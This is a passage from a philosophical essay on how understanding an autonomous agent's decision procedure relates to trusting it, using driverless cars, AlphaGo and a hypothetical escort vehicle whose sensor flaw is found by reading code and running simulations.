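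Danks thinks driverless cars make both kinds of trust difficult. An autonomous system is useful partly because it can find good solutions that people didn't expect. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat a champion partly with a move that no human would have made. Passengers who try to guess why a car did something will probably be wrong, because it doesn't make decisions the way they do. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down in case a child is chasing it. A driverless car may detect only an obstacle and swerve around it without slowing.

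The AlphaGo example shows that an agent's success can be predictable even when its individual actions are hard to predict. Nobody expected that move, but anyone who knew the program's record could expect it to play well. A user who cares only about the result can rely on such a record. But a passenger who may have to take over from a self-driving car needs to know what the car is about to do.

Danks is right that she can't learn the car's reasons just by watching it, but reading its procedure might help. If she knew that it steers around small objects and brakes only for people it has already detected, she wouldn't expect it to slow down for the ball. She would understand why it acts as it does without imagining that it has beliefs or wishes.

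This still wouldn't give her the kind of understanding that Danks has of his wife. Someone who knows that a friend cares about children can predict that the friend will slow down for a ball, a kite or an empty pushchair. The car's rule about small objects doesn't cover a pushchair, and the car has no general concern for children that would make it slow down anyway. Knowing why a machine acts is therefore less useful for predicting what it will do in new situations than knowing why a person acts.

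### Would complete understanding leave anything to trust?

Trust involves risk, so a user who understood an agent completely might seem to have no need to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only if the user thinks a bad outcome is possible. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance when complete understanding is impractical, and that trust tends to matter less in stable, well-structured settings. If that is right, Israelsen and Ahmed's argument may seem self-defeating, because perfect inspection would remove the trust it was supposed to improve.

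The puzzle disappears once one separates understanding the agent from knowing what will happen. Suppose the supervisor knows everything about the escort vehicle's software. With eight minutes left and an estimated 0.3 chance of a pursuer ahead, she knows for certain that the vehicle will go straight. If the estimate is accurate, the vehicle will still meet a pursuer three times out of ten, so she has to decide whether to depend on it despite that risk.

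In simpler cases, complete understanding can remove the need for trust. Someone who has read and understood a short program for sorting her invoices knows where every file will go, so she can use it without any real risk. The aim was to rely on the program in the right cases, and she can now do that without trusting it. For most agents, reading how they decide will leave a user with fewer things to take on trust and help her see what they are.

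### Using both

One person's understanding of an agent can support another person's extrinsic trust in it. Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's opinion as extrinsic evidence for everyone else, and the expert need not depend on the agent. Users often have to rely on experts in this way. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that ordinary people affected by a model's decisions can't reasonably be expected to assess its reliability, because this takes statistical and computational expertise. A traveller also can't test a booking agent thousands of times, so she has to trust someone who has. A track record is therefore not necessarily easier for users to check than a decision procedure.

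Testers can also read a procedure to find out what to test. Suppose the escort vehicle has completed 200 missions with no sign of a problem, but none of them involved jammed sensors. An engineer reads the program that combines the sensor reports and notices that it treats a lack of reports much like a report of an empty road, so she simulates 40 missions with jammed sensors. The vehicle runs into the pursuer in 22 of them. She can then tell the supervisor not to send it out when the sensors are silent, and the supervisor can follow this advice without reading any code.

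The engineer needed the simulations as well as the code. If the vehicle had escaped in 39 of the 40 missions, perhaps because its usual routes avoided the pursuer anyway, she would have learned that the flaw rarely mattered under those conditions, which she might not have discovered from the code alone.
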